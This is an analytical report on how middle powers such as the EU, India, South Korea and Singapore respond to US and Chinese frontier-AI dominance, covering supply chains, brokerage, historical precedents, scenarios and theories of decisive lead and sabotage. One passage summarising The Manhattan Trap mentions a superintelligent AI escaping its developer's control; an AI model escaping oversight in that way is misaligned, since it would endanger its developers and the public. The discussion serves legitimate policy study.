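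The European Union is the only group of states here that is pooling money on a large scale. Its plan, InvestAI, originally included €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven of them. It expects to provide at most €10 billion of public money and to attract at least €20 billion from investors. Even the combined €30 billion is about $35 billion, or 5% of what Brookings expects five American companies to invest in 2026 alone. Member states also compete over where the centres will go, which may spread the money too thinly to train a frontier model at any of them.

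Some dependent allies hold parts of the supply chain that the United States cannot easily replace. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Japan supplies many of the chemicals and wafers, and South Korean firms make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. If the United States cut off their access to AI models, these governments could in principle respond by withholding supplies. No leader was reported to have threatened this at the G7 summit in June.

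Countries that supply essential AI hardware have good reasons to be cautious about withholding it. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the US government some legal control over where they go. Withholding memory chips would hurt the Korean companies that sell them, and a country that depends on American troops would also be risking its security. Controlling an essential input probably helps a supplier more by giving the United States a reason to treat it well than by letting it cut off supply. Few outside states control such an input. Malaysia does roughly 13% of the world's chip packaging and testing, but other countries could take over much of this work in time.

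### Build, adopt or bargain

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) offers four strategies: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one AI power, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. The strategies work better as a list of tools than as a choice of one course, and most of the governments above combine them. South Korea specialises in memory chips and is an American ally, while India hedges but has signed an American supply-chain agreement.

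Brookings argues that no middle power can match the United States or China, and that none should cut itself off from them. It says middle powers should keep enough alternatives to depend on the two countries without becoming subordinate to them. Since Chinese open models cost almost nothing, it sees little point in paying to build another general-purpose model. It recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where buyers care about who controls the system as well as what it costs.

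Its most practical proposal is that EU public authorities promise part of their spending to suppliers from participating countries. They spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, works and services, so 0.5% of that would give the suppliers €10 billion in orders every year, as much as the whole public contribution to the gigafactories. Companies could borrow against those orders, as Airbus did with commitments from its first customers. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards but produced no competitor to the American companies because nobody was responsible for delivering a product.

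The proposal's weak point is its cost. Brookings thinks a credible programme would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but acknowledges that existing European and national funding instruments could plausibly supply only tens of billions. It also expects Washington to respond, perhaps with new conditions on chip licences. The proposal is mainly for dependent allies, since India would join only later. The European Council on Foreign Relations proposes a club of middle powers that would include India, which would want different things from it than a dependent ally such as Japan would.

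The policy writers Anton Leicht and Dean Ball put more weight on adoption and bargaining. A country that uses the best foreign models in its hospitals and factories gets much of the economic benefit without paying to train them, and it can direct its political effort to securing better terms of supply. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European-owned digital infrastructure, argues that closer integration with American laboratories only deepens their capture of Europe.

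They disagree mainly about how adoption affects a customer's bargaining power. Losing a country that uses American AI everywhere would hurt the supplier. But the country would also find it harder to leave each year, as staff learn one system and data accumulates inside it. Which effect is larger depends on how easily the customer can switch. If a tax office could change models within a month, wide adoption would strengthen its position. If the change would take three years, Caffarra is probably right. The June cut-off was too short to settle the matter.

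### Can states in the middle act as brokers?

Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that South Korea, Singapore and India can do more than choose among suppliers. Nobody can fully explain how a large AI model reaches its answers, and the United States and China cannot verify each other's claims about their systems, so both have to rely on audits, certificates and agreed procedures. In Tran's theory, a technically capable state with ties to both powers can gain influence by providing these or by delaying its own commitments until it gets a better offer.

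South Korea has been able to delay US restrictions on its companies' chip plants in China. After the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, South Korea obtained exemptions that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep equipping their plants there. Tran reads this as a reward for being indispensable to both sides, but Washington also had its own reasons to keep the plants running, since they supply memory chips to the world market. In August 2025 Washington announced the end of the open-ended exemptions, and it later replaced them with one-year approvals. South Korea had enough leverage to avoid a complete ban, but Washington can reconsider its decision each year.

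Tran also gets the order of events wrong, presenting South Korea's favoured status under the Biden administration's chip export rules as part of the country's response to American threats in mid-2025. Those rules dated from January 2025, and the Trump administration had dropped them by May.

Singapore's influence supposedly comes from trusted procedures, such as the voluntary AI governance framework it introduced in 2019. Companies and industry groups have used the framework, which shows that it is useful but not that Singapore mediates between the blocs. Stronger evidence would be an American agency accepting a Chinese system because Singapore had certified it, but Tran gives no such example.

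At the 2023 G20 summit in Delhi, India pushed governments to discuss AI as a matter of development and inclusion as well as risk. The United States refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but a year later both it and China endorsed the declaration of India's own summit. This supports Tran better than the examples in the paper do, although the two powers may have signed because the Indian declaration was voluntary and demanded little.

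Tran considers all three states influential and does not compare them with a similar state that tried to broker and failed. South Korea is a treaty ally with American troops on its soil, while the other two are outside states. Tran uses network theory only as a way of thinking about position and does not claim a complete causal explanation. The paper makes brokerage plausible but does not show that a broker led either power to change an important AI policy.

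### Reactions to the US–China dialogue

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to talk directly about AI risks, and their announcement gave no third country a role. During about eight hours of talks in New York, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a channel for such incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November.

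Much of the public response in third countries came from commentators. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an Indian commentary in The Tribune, complains that the two powers have "built a private room for themselves". It also doubts that their channel will work, because they have not defined what counts as an AI incident. But it says India has an opening, since Washington and Beijing will still compete for its market and may find it hard to collude. The European commentary in The Brussels Times is gloomier and concludes that the rest of the world is not part of the conversation.

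*The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?*, in Singapore's Business Times, focuses more on what the summit left out. The two leaders did not discuss chip export controls, so third countries remain under pressure from both sides. The article warns that if Washington forces these countries to choose, more of them may turn to China's cheaper and more open models. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, in the Indian Express, is less hostile to talks between the two powers, arguing that no system of rules can work without China. These are individual writers' opinions, and their governments may see the dialogue differently.

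A few days before the summit, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union had published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They wanted mandatory testing, outside review and reports between governments about serious incidents, and asked the United Nations to consider a body that could verify compliance. Germany, Canada and Australia signed, as did outside states such as Singapore, Kenya, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China and India did not. The statement shows that these allies and outside states wanted something broader than a channel between two governments, though it came before the dialogue and so cannot be a reaction to it.

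### Where the labels fail

None of the ten governments in the table has formed a military alliance against the United States because of AI. Their AI model programmes might be what Layne calls economic prebalancing, but South Korea's contest would look much the same if its government fully trusted Washington and only wanted to export software.

WAICO looks more like soft balancing, at least for some members. Russia and Iran resist American power almost everywhere, and an organisation without the United States gives them one more place to do it. Brazil and Indonesia are harder to classify because they have given up nothing to join. China's ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. The invitation may be only a gesture, but other members can point to it when they deny having joined an anti-American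 bloc.

The Call for Control would limit what American companies can do, but it does not meet the earlier test for soft balancing. Its signatories want the same rules for Chinese developers, so they object to how companies build powerful AI rather than to American power as such.

Hedging best describes what Singapore, Malaysia and India are doing. The Emirates come closest to bandwagoning for profit, though they still fund their own models. The term "bandwagoning" adds little to an account of Japan or Canada, because both sided with the United States decades before American AI could have been a reason to.

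A single label also hides differences between layers of the technology. India relies on American chips, runs Chinese weights on its own servers, pays for Indian models and has signed an American agreement on supply chains. "Hedging" is a reasonable description of all this, but it does not show which dependence would hurt India most. Such labels also imply that a government makes the choice, whereas a hospital in Jakarta may use a Chinese model because a programmer found it cheap.

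Kazakhstan may be a clearer test than any of the larger states. It has signed Pax Silica, the Call for Control and the founding agreement of WAICO. If the State Department sends its letter, Kazakhstan will have to leave WAICO, leave Pax Silica, or stay in both and see whether Washington follows through.

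## How far the historical evidence applies to frontier AI

Kazakhstan wants to keep both an American and a Chinese partner, much as the neutral Netherlands, which depended on British cables, paid for a second route through a German company in 1905. The comparison is useful only if frontier AI works like a cable network in the ways that mattered to the Dutch, such as who could interrupt the service and how long a replacement took to build.

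### Frontier AI beside four earlier technologies

In the table, Britain before 1914 leads in sea power and cables, and the United States leads in atomic weapons and satellite navigation.

| Technology | Owner | How visible the lead is | How fast others could copy it | Can the leader revoke access remotely? | Direct threat to outside states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea power | the state | high, since anyone could count ships | three years for a modern battleship, decades for a fleet | no, exclusion took warships | high for any state with a coast |
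| Cables | mostly private companies under British law | high | about ten years for a few long lines | yes, at relay stations such as Aden | low |
| Atomic weapons | the state | existence public, numbers secret | four years for the Soviet Union, seven for Britain | no, since other states had no bombs to lose | high in principle |
| Satellite navigation | the armed forces | high, since anyone could use a receiver | almost 18 years for Galileo | yes, within a region | low, except as a guide for weapons |
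| Frontier AI | private companies under American or Chinese law | partial, since outsiders cannot test unreleased models | months for models, years for chips | yes for rented models, no for downloaded ones | real in cyber operations, disputed elsewhere |

Neutral governments formed leagues against Britain when it was stopping their ships, but not when it simply had a large fleet. This suggests that outside states respond more to a leader's conduct than to the size of its lead. The same should hold for AI, because an AI leader can also provoke its customers in many ways while its lead stays the same. The finding that great powers rarely ally against sea powers is harder to apply to AI. It may have depended on open markets or on the sea as a barrier to attack, and an AI leader can close its market with a letter and attack a computer network from any distance.

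Telegraph cables are the closest match to frontier AI, because private companies sold the service and the British government overrode them during a war. Gupta describes a similar case from 2026, when the American company Planet Labs withheld satellite images of Iran and the surrounding war zone at the White House's request. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that companies could also cut off a weaker state for their own reasons, in a dispute over taxes or content moderation.

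The cable record suggests that customers want a second route after a visible interruption, and that this route protects them better when the leader is at war with another country than when it is at war with them. Both inferences apply to AI, but a second route can now take less time and money to obtain. A German company needed years and roughly £1 million to reach New York by cable, whereas a ministry can download an open-weight model in hours. If the ministry already has the chips to run the model, it may be less likely to turn to another bloc after an interruption.

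The atomic case still suggests that allies stay with a protector that denies them its technology, as Britain stayed with the United States. It is a poor guide to how well a follower can manage with inferior technology. Britain never had more than a small fraction of the American arsenal, but it needed only enough bombs to destroy a few Soviet cities. By contrast, nobody knows whether a country whose AI is six months behind could use it to protect a power grid against a better model.

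Galileo showed that allies will build a substitute if they can afford it and the leader does not punish its users. This lesson applies to translation, office work and other tasks for which an older model is good enough, but not to the frontier, which moves too fast. A project begun in 2026 to match that year's models would finish around 2044 if it took as long as Galileo.

The last column may understate the threat to outside states, because the military uses of a general-purpose technology can take time to appear. OpenAI's *International security* gives the example of the marine chronometer, a clock that sailors used to work out their longitude. Its makers intended it for commercial navigation, but it also helped European navies reach states that had been safe from them. The history is sound, though OpenAI has an interest in presenting AI as similarly important.

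### Carnegie's four scenarios

Which precedent applies best depends partly on how the technology develops. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argue that two variables should determine a middle power's strategy (Winter-Levy 2026). These are the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", meaning the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives.

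Winter-Levy acknowledges that the variables are not fully independent. Suppose a cheap alternative always trails the best system by seven months. If capability on some invented scale doubles every year, the best system is 1.5 times as capable as the alternative. If it doubles every four months, the ratio is 3.4, and if it doubles every two months, the ratio is 11. The same lag in months can therefore become a much larger capability gap when progress speeds up.

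The variables combine into four scenarios. Winter-Levy describes Chokepoint World as fast progress with a large gap, and the other three names fit the remaining combinations as shown. This report derives the last two columns from the theories and historical cases. They extend the Carnegie scenarios and are not Carnegie's findings.

| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Balancing by outside states | Cohesion of the leader's alliance |
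|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | fast | large | strong motive but little chance of success, so most seek a patron | allies comply because they have no alternative, and resent it |
| Transform or Die | fast | small | little point, because the leader cannot ration access | depends on how evenly allies adopt AI and whether they help one another against attacks |
| Tiered Access | slow | large | most likely, because states have both a motive and time | strain between favoured allies and the rest |
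| Adopt for Advantage | slow | small | little motive | mostly unaffected, with quarrels about trade |

In Chokepoint World, AI companies learn to prevent distillation, export controls preserve the American lead in chips, and Washington closes the most powerful models to the public. Allied governments lobby for access for their own agencies. This resembles the atomic monopoly, except that allies would need the technology for their economies as well as their defence. Their cooperation would therefore be weak evidence of legitimacy.

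Although the leader is less dangerous under Tiered Access than in Chokepoint World, balancing is more likely. Europe had almost two decades to build Galileo, and France and Germany had more than a decade to extend their cables before 1914. A slow frontier would give today's governments similar time to pool money and train engineers, and a large premium would give them a reason to do it. Under Transform or Die, a government's main worry would be the number of states and criminals with dangerous models, so a coalition against the leader would not address most of the threat.

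Writers from outside states disagree about whether followers will keep up with the AI frontier. oiip's *The Great AI Game*, from an institute in neutral Austria, describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open models keep catching up with the frontier, and calls it the great equaliser, at least for now. It concludes that most states can get enough AI without building frontier models. The Indian Express' *Don't bet on an AI trickle-down* argues that AI helps to build better AI, so a follower's lag could become permanent before cheap copies arrive. The evidence in 2026 was mixed. Progress was fast, and the advantage of frontier models was small for office work but larger for cybersecurity.

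AI progress could still slow. In the "Plateau" scenario of the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, progress stalls and Europe gains by running smaller, cheaper models locally. But the scenario has models still making basic reasoning errors in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the breakthroughs in mathematics and cybersecurity that RAND's *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) lists. If progress does stall, it will stall later and at a higher level of capability than the scenario assumes.

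Winter-Levy recommends that governments seek leverage at chokepoints in the supply chain, which would be valuable in almost every scenario and most valuable in the dangerous ones. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* instead urges middle powers to concentrate on using frontier AI in government and the economy. This would work well if the premium stays small. In Chokepoint World it would make a cut-off more harmful, so a country that followed this advice would also want some of the leverage Winter-Levy recommends.

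### The claim that AI could give a decisive lead

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, set out the argument for a decisive lead, which they call the "dominance doctrine". On this view, AI systems will at some point do most of the work of improving AI. The leader then improves faster than its rivals can, because better systems produce better successors. It uses its lead to develop weapons, missile defences and cyberattacks that could disable a rival's nuclear forces, and can then stop every other AI programme by threat or by force. A small lead at the right moment would therefore be enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, thinks a lead of months could be decisive.

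Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, state two conditions more precisely. The new AI has to bring a very rapid leap in military capability, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. It also has to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a leader that can't prevent nuclear retaliation may be much stronger than its rival and still be unable to impose its will.

Imitation is one reason to doubt that a lead would last long enough. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. They train on the outputs of American models, use efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, and pick up ideas from publications, gossip and espionage. A leader that kept its best models to itself might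 recover some of that difference without improving its own research.

Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch to investors, which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. So far the evidence is against this early forecast, since Chinese models were still only months behind in late 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. But the forecast was about later generations of models, so it could still come true.

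AI may also take so long to adopt that rivals and outside states have years to respond. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it through their whole economy, which requires many ordinary engineers and takes decades. Germany led in chemicals before 1914, but the United States became the leading industrial power by applying machine tools across many industries. Japan did well in electronics in the 1980s, but American firms made wider use of computers. Ding's cases are about economic growth, however, and a cyber weapon can work before AI has spread through the economy. RAND takes a middle position. It expects discoveries made with AI to spread quickly, including to rivals, and thinks the American government has only a short time to turn each one into a military or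 defensive capability.

A disarming attack faces large physical obstacles. The leader would have to find submarines and mobile missiles and destroy nearly all of them at once. If a rival has 100 warheads ready to fire and the leader can stop each with 99% reliability, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. At 99.9% reliability, the chance is about 10%. These figures assume that each warhead's fate is independent of the others, but a cyberattack on the command system might stop all of them, or a single mistake in the plan might let them all through. The leader couldn't test the plan by rehearsing it on the real target. RAND notes that AI does best where a machine can check the answer, as in a mathematical proof. A disarming attack allows almost no such check before it is launched.

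Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that a leading state's choice depends on whether AI reaches superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself. If it does, even a narrow lead could be decisive. If progress remains uneven and eventually hits limits, spreading AI through the economy is a better use of money. The objections leave a decisive lead possible but make it depend on several conditions holding at once, so an outside state should consider it less likely than a large and useful lead. A low probability can still justify some insurance, given what the state could lose.

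### Sabotage, restraint and third states

Rivals could also attack the leader's AI project before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang base a theory of deterrence on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A state that saw a rival heading for sole control of superintelligence would first spy on the project and disrupt it covertly. If that failed, it could openly attack power supplies or data centres. In the resulting standoff, which the paper calls "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" by analogy with mutual assured destruction, each power refrains from a bid for dominance because it expects the others to wreck it.

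The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weak on timing. A nuclear state can retaliate after an attack, but a state that threatens to sabotage an AI project has to act before the project succeeds, and has to judge from outside when that is about to happen. If it acts too early, it starts a conflict over an ordinary training run, and if it waits too long, its threat is worthless. *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, a RAND video (Chessen, 2026), includes deterrence among seven strategies for superintelligence that all rest on unresolved assumptions.

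*The Manhattan Trap* takes its name from proposals for an American crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. Katzke and Futerman argue that if the assumptions behind these proposals are true, racing would be self-defeating. If superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, a rival has reason to attack the project. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also endanger its developer if it escaped control. And if the project succeeded, the few people in charge would have so much power at home that liberal democracy might not survive.

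Katzke and Futerman therefore see a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side likes mutual restraint best and races only if it expects the other to, so reliable verification could be enough to stop the race. Whether the AI race is a trust dilemma depends on what leaders want, since a president who expects to win safely may prefer racing to restraint. Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, cited in Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*), which suggests that at least one leader thinks the prize is worth racing for.

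Both theories are mainly about the powers that could build superintelligence or stop others from building it, but they also have consequences for third states. Katzke and Futerman name data centres and chip factories as likely targets, and many of these are outside the United States. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the United Arab Emirates hosts American data centres. If rivals prepared for sabotage, hosting the leader's technology would carry a greater risk of entrapment than it did in the Iran war, because the technology itself would be the reason for an attack.

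Most outside states could not sabotage an American or Chinese project themselves and would depend on the rival superpower to do it. India, for instance, might be safer if China could prevent an American monopoly and the United States could prevent a Chinese one, even if India helped neither, so it has a reason to free ride. An agreement between the two powers would protect India from a monopoly but leave it facing a duopoly. Third states might gain some influence by helping to verify the agreement, much as Austria hosts the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors.

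Aschenbrenner proposes that once an American victory is certain, the United States should offer its adversaries non-interference and a share of the benefits if they accept limits on superintelligence. This is close to Ikenberry's strategic restraint, but the offer would come when it is least credible. Other states would have more reason to trust guarantees made earlier, while they still had something to withhold from the United States.

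Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison leaves out the conquistadors' local allies, who matter most for third states. Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521 with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, many from Tlaxcala, which had long been at war with the Aztecs. Smallpox had also weakened the defenders. The Tlaxcalans sided with the better-armed newcomer against a familiar enemy and ended up under Spanish rule, though with some privileges.

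### Balance early or join the leader?

States that believe a decisive lead is possible may balance against the leader early, because they would be helpless later. But if they conclude that it is already too late to resist, they may instead bandwagon with the leader while it still wants partners.

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, proposes a plan for early balancing, though he would prefer to bargain for access to American AI. He argues that if frontier AI is decisive and Washington is unreliable, a country needs a frontier system of its own, which only a coalition could afford. He names the European Union, Canada and Australia as likely founders. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, since they need American security guarantees. He also expects the United States to tempt members away with data centres and exemptions from export controls, so members would have to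 commit most of their money and talent in advance. The founders he names are mainly allies that depend on the United States, and they do not include India or Indonesia.

*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, argues for bandwagoning. It describes a scenario in which the United States produces 99% of the world's output, and advises democracies to help the United States beat China in return for continued access to AI and military technology. Chatham House argues more mildly that alignment can be the most rational choice for a state that faces acute security threats or has limited technical capacity. It adds that junior partners have few options if the superpower's priorities change.

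The two predictions can come from the same reasoning, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a state would lose 20 units if a decisive lead emerged and nobody stopped it. It can use 3 units to balance now, with a 40% chance of preventing the loss, or wait a year to learn whether the lead will be decisive. If balancing would still have a 30% chance of success after a year, the state should act now only if it thinks a decisive lead is more than 60% likely. If the chance would fall to 10%, balancing later would use more than it could be expected to save, so the state should act now if it thinks a decisive lead is more than 37.5% likely. But if the chance is only 10% today, the state should not balance, however likely the lead is.

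Fast progress therefore encourages states to balance early, while balancing can still work, and discourages them from balancing once it no longer can. The chance of success also depends on who else joins, so states with similar fears may choose differently because some trust their partners more than others do. The following observations would help distinguish the two kinds of behaviour.

| What to watch | Favours early balancing | Favours bandwagoning |
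|---|---|---|
| Spending on national or joint models | rises as the gap widens, even without a cut-off | falls in return for access to the leader's models |
| Suppliers of essential hardware | jointly threaten to withhold it from the leader | restrict sales to the leader's rival at its request |
| The rival's technology | governments choose it even where the leader's is better and available | governments remove it to please the leader |
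| Individual offers from the leader | coalition members refuse them | members accept and leave |
| Bases and intelligence | states restrict the leader's use of them | states offer what they previously refused |

A government might rent the best model for its price and quality alone, so renting it is not evidence for either prediction. Likewise, if Japan moves closer to the United States after a clash with China at sea, the clash explains the change better than AI does. The most informative cases would be outside states whose policy changed when the AI gap did, but whose neighbours had not become more threatening.

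Some current behavior supports each prediction. Canada is working harder to build satellites independent of the United States, according to Búsqueda's *Las limitaciones del plan de las potencias medias*, which also doubts that middle powers can catch up in AI. Prime Minister Mark Carney justified the policy by citing the limits on Ukraine's access to Starlink, so Canada is responding to a denial of access rather than to the size of a lead. The Emirates' bargain for American chips looks more like bandwagoning. RUSI's *Middle Powers and the Illusion of a Post-America Middle East* says the Gulf states' growing independence may mean that they have become powers that shape their region, or only that they have more room to act under continued American supremacy.

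Governments might also do neither because they have not noticed the problem. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that middle powers misjudge the scope and speed of AI progress and are weakening their positions as a result. AI capabilities are harder to observe than the British battleships that German planners could count before 1914, because no ministry can measure a model that its developer has not released. From outside, it is hard to tell whether a government has accepted a lead or failed to notice it.

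### If China led

Imitation can take companies only as far as the frontier. To take the lead, Chinese companies would need something else, such as a better training method, a large domestic supply of chips, or an American slowdown much longer than China's remaining lag. ChinaTalk argues that moderate American restraint would probably not give China the lead, because Chinese developers would have less to copy.

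China's neighbours would have more reason to fear a Chinese lead than an American one of the same size, because China is a land power with disputes along its borders and at sea. India, Japan and the Philippines would probably balance against China. Brazil and Kenya are far from China and share no border with it, so price and access should matter more to them. McFaul, in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, expects developing countries to buy cheaper Chinese AI whatever Washington says about communism, especially if the United States offers no alternative.

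If China took the lead, outside states would have to reconsider its openness. AI Frontiers observes that restricting exports would not yet give China much leverage, because it is behind in both models and computing power. That may be why it gives its models away. Once ahead, China could keep its best models closed, and AI Frontiers adds that the danger of misuse might force it to. Countries that relied on Chinese models would then depend on Beijing for the next generation, as America's customers now depend on Washington.

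Outside states might find China's intentions easier to identify than America's, but no more reassuring. Segal thinks there is little doubt that the Communist Party commands China's technology companies, whereas American companies and their government quarrel in public. An outside state would therefore know whom to blame if China cut off supply. If Ikenberry is right that democracies can bind themselves more credibly, that state would also have less reason to believe a Chinese promise to supply it than an American one.

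China has hardly any formal allies, so a lead in AI would mainly affect cohesion among the allies of the United States. After Sputnik, NATO governments asked for more American protection, and they would probably do so again as long as American forces could still defend them. If a Chinese AI could disable those forces, American protection would lose much of its value, and the countries closest to China would be the first to face a choice between balancing against it and bandwagoning with it. South Korea could try to build its own deterrent or seek terms with Beijing. Germany, thousands of kilometres away and more worried about Russia, might do neither, and the two allies would then want different things from Washington.
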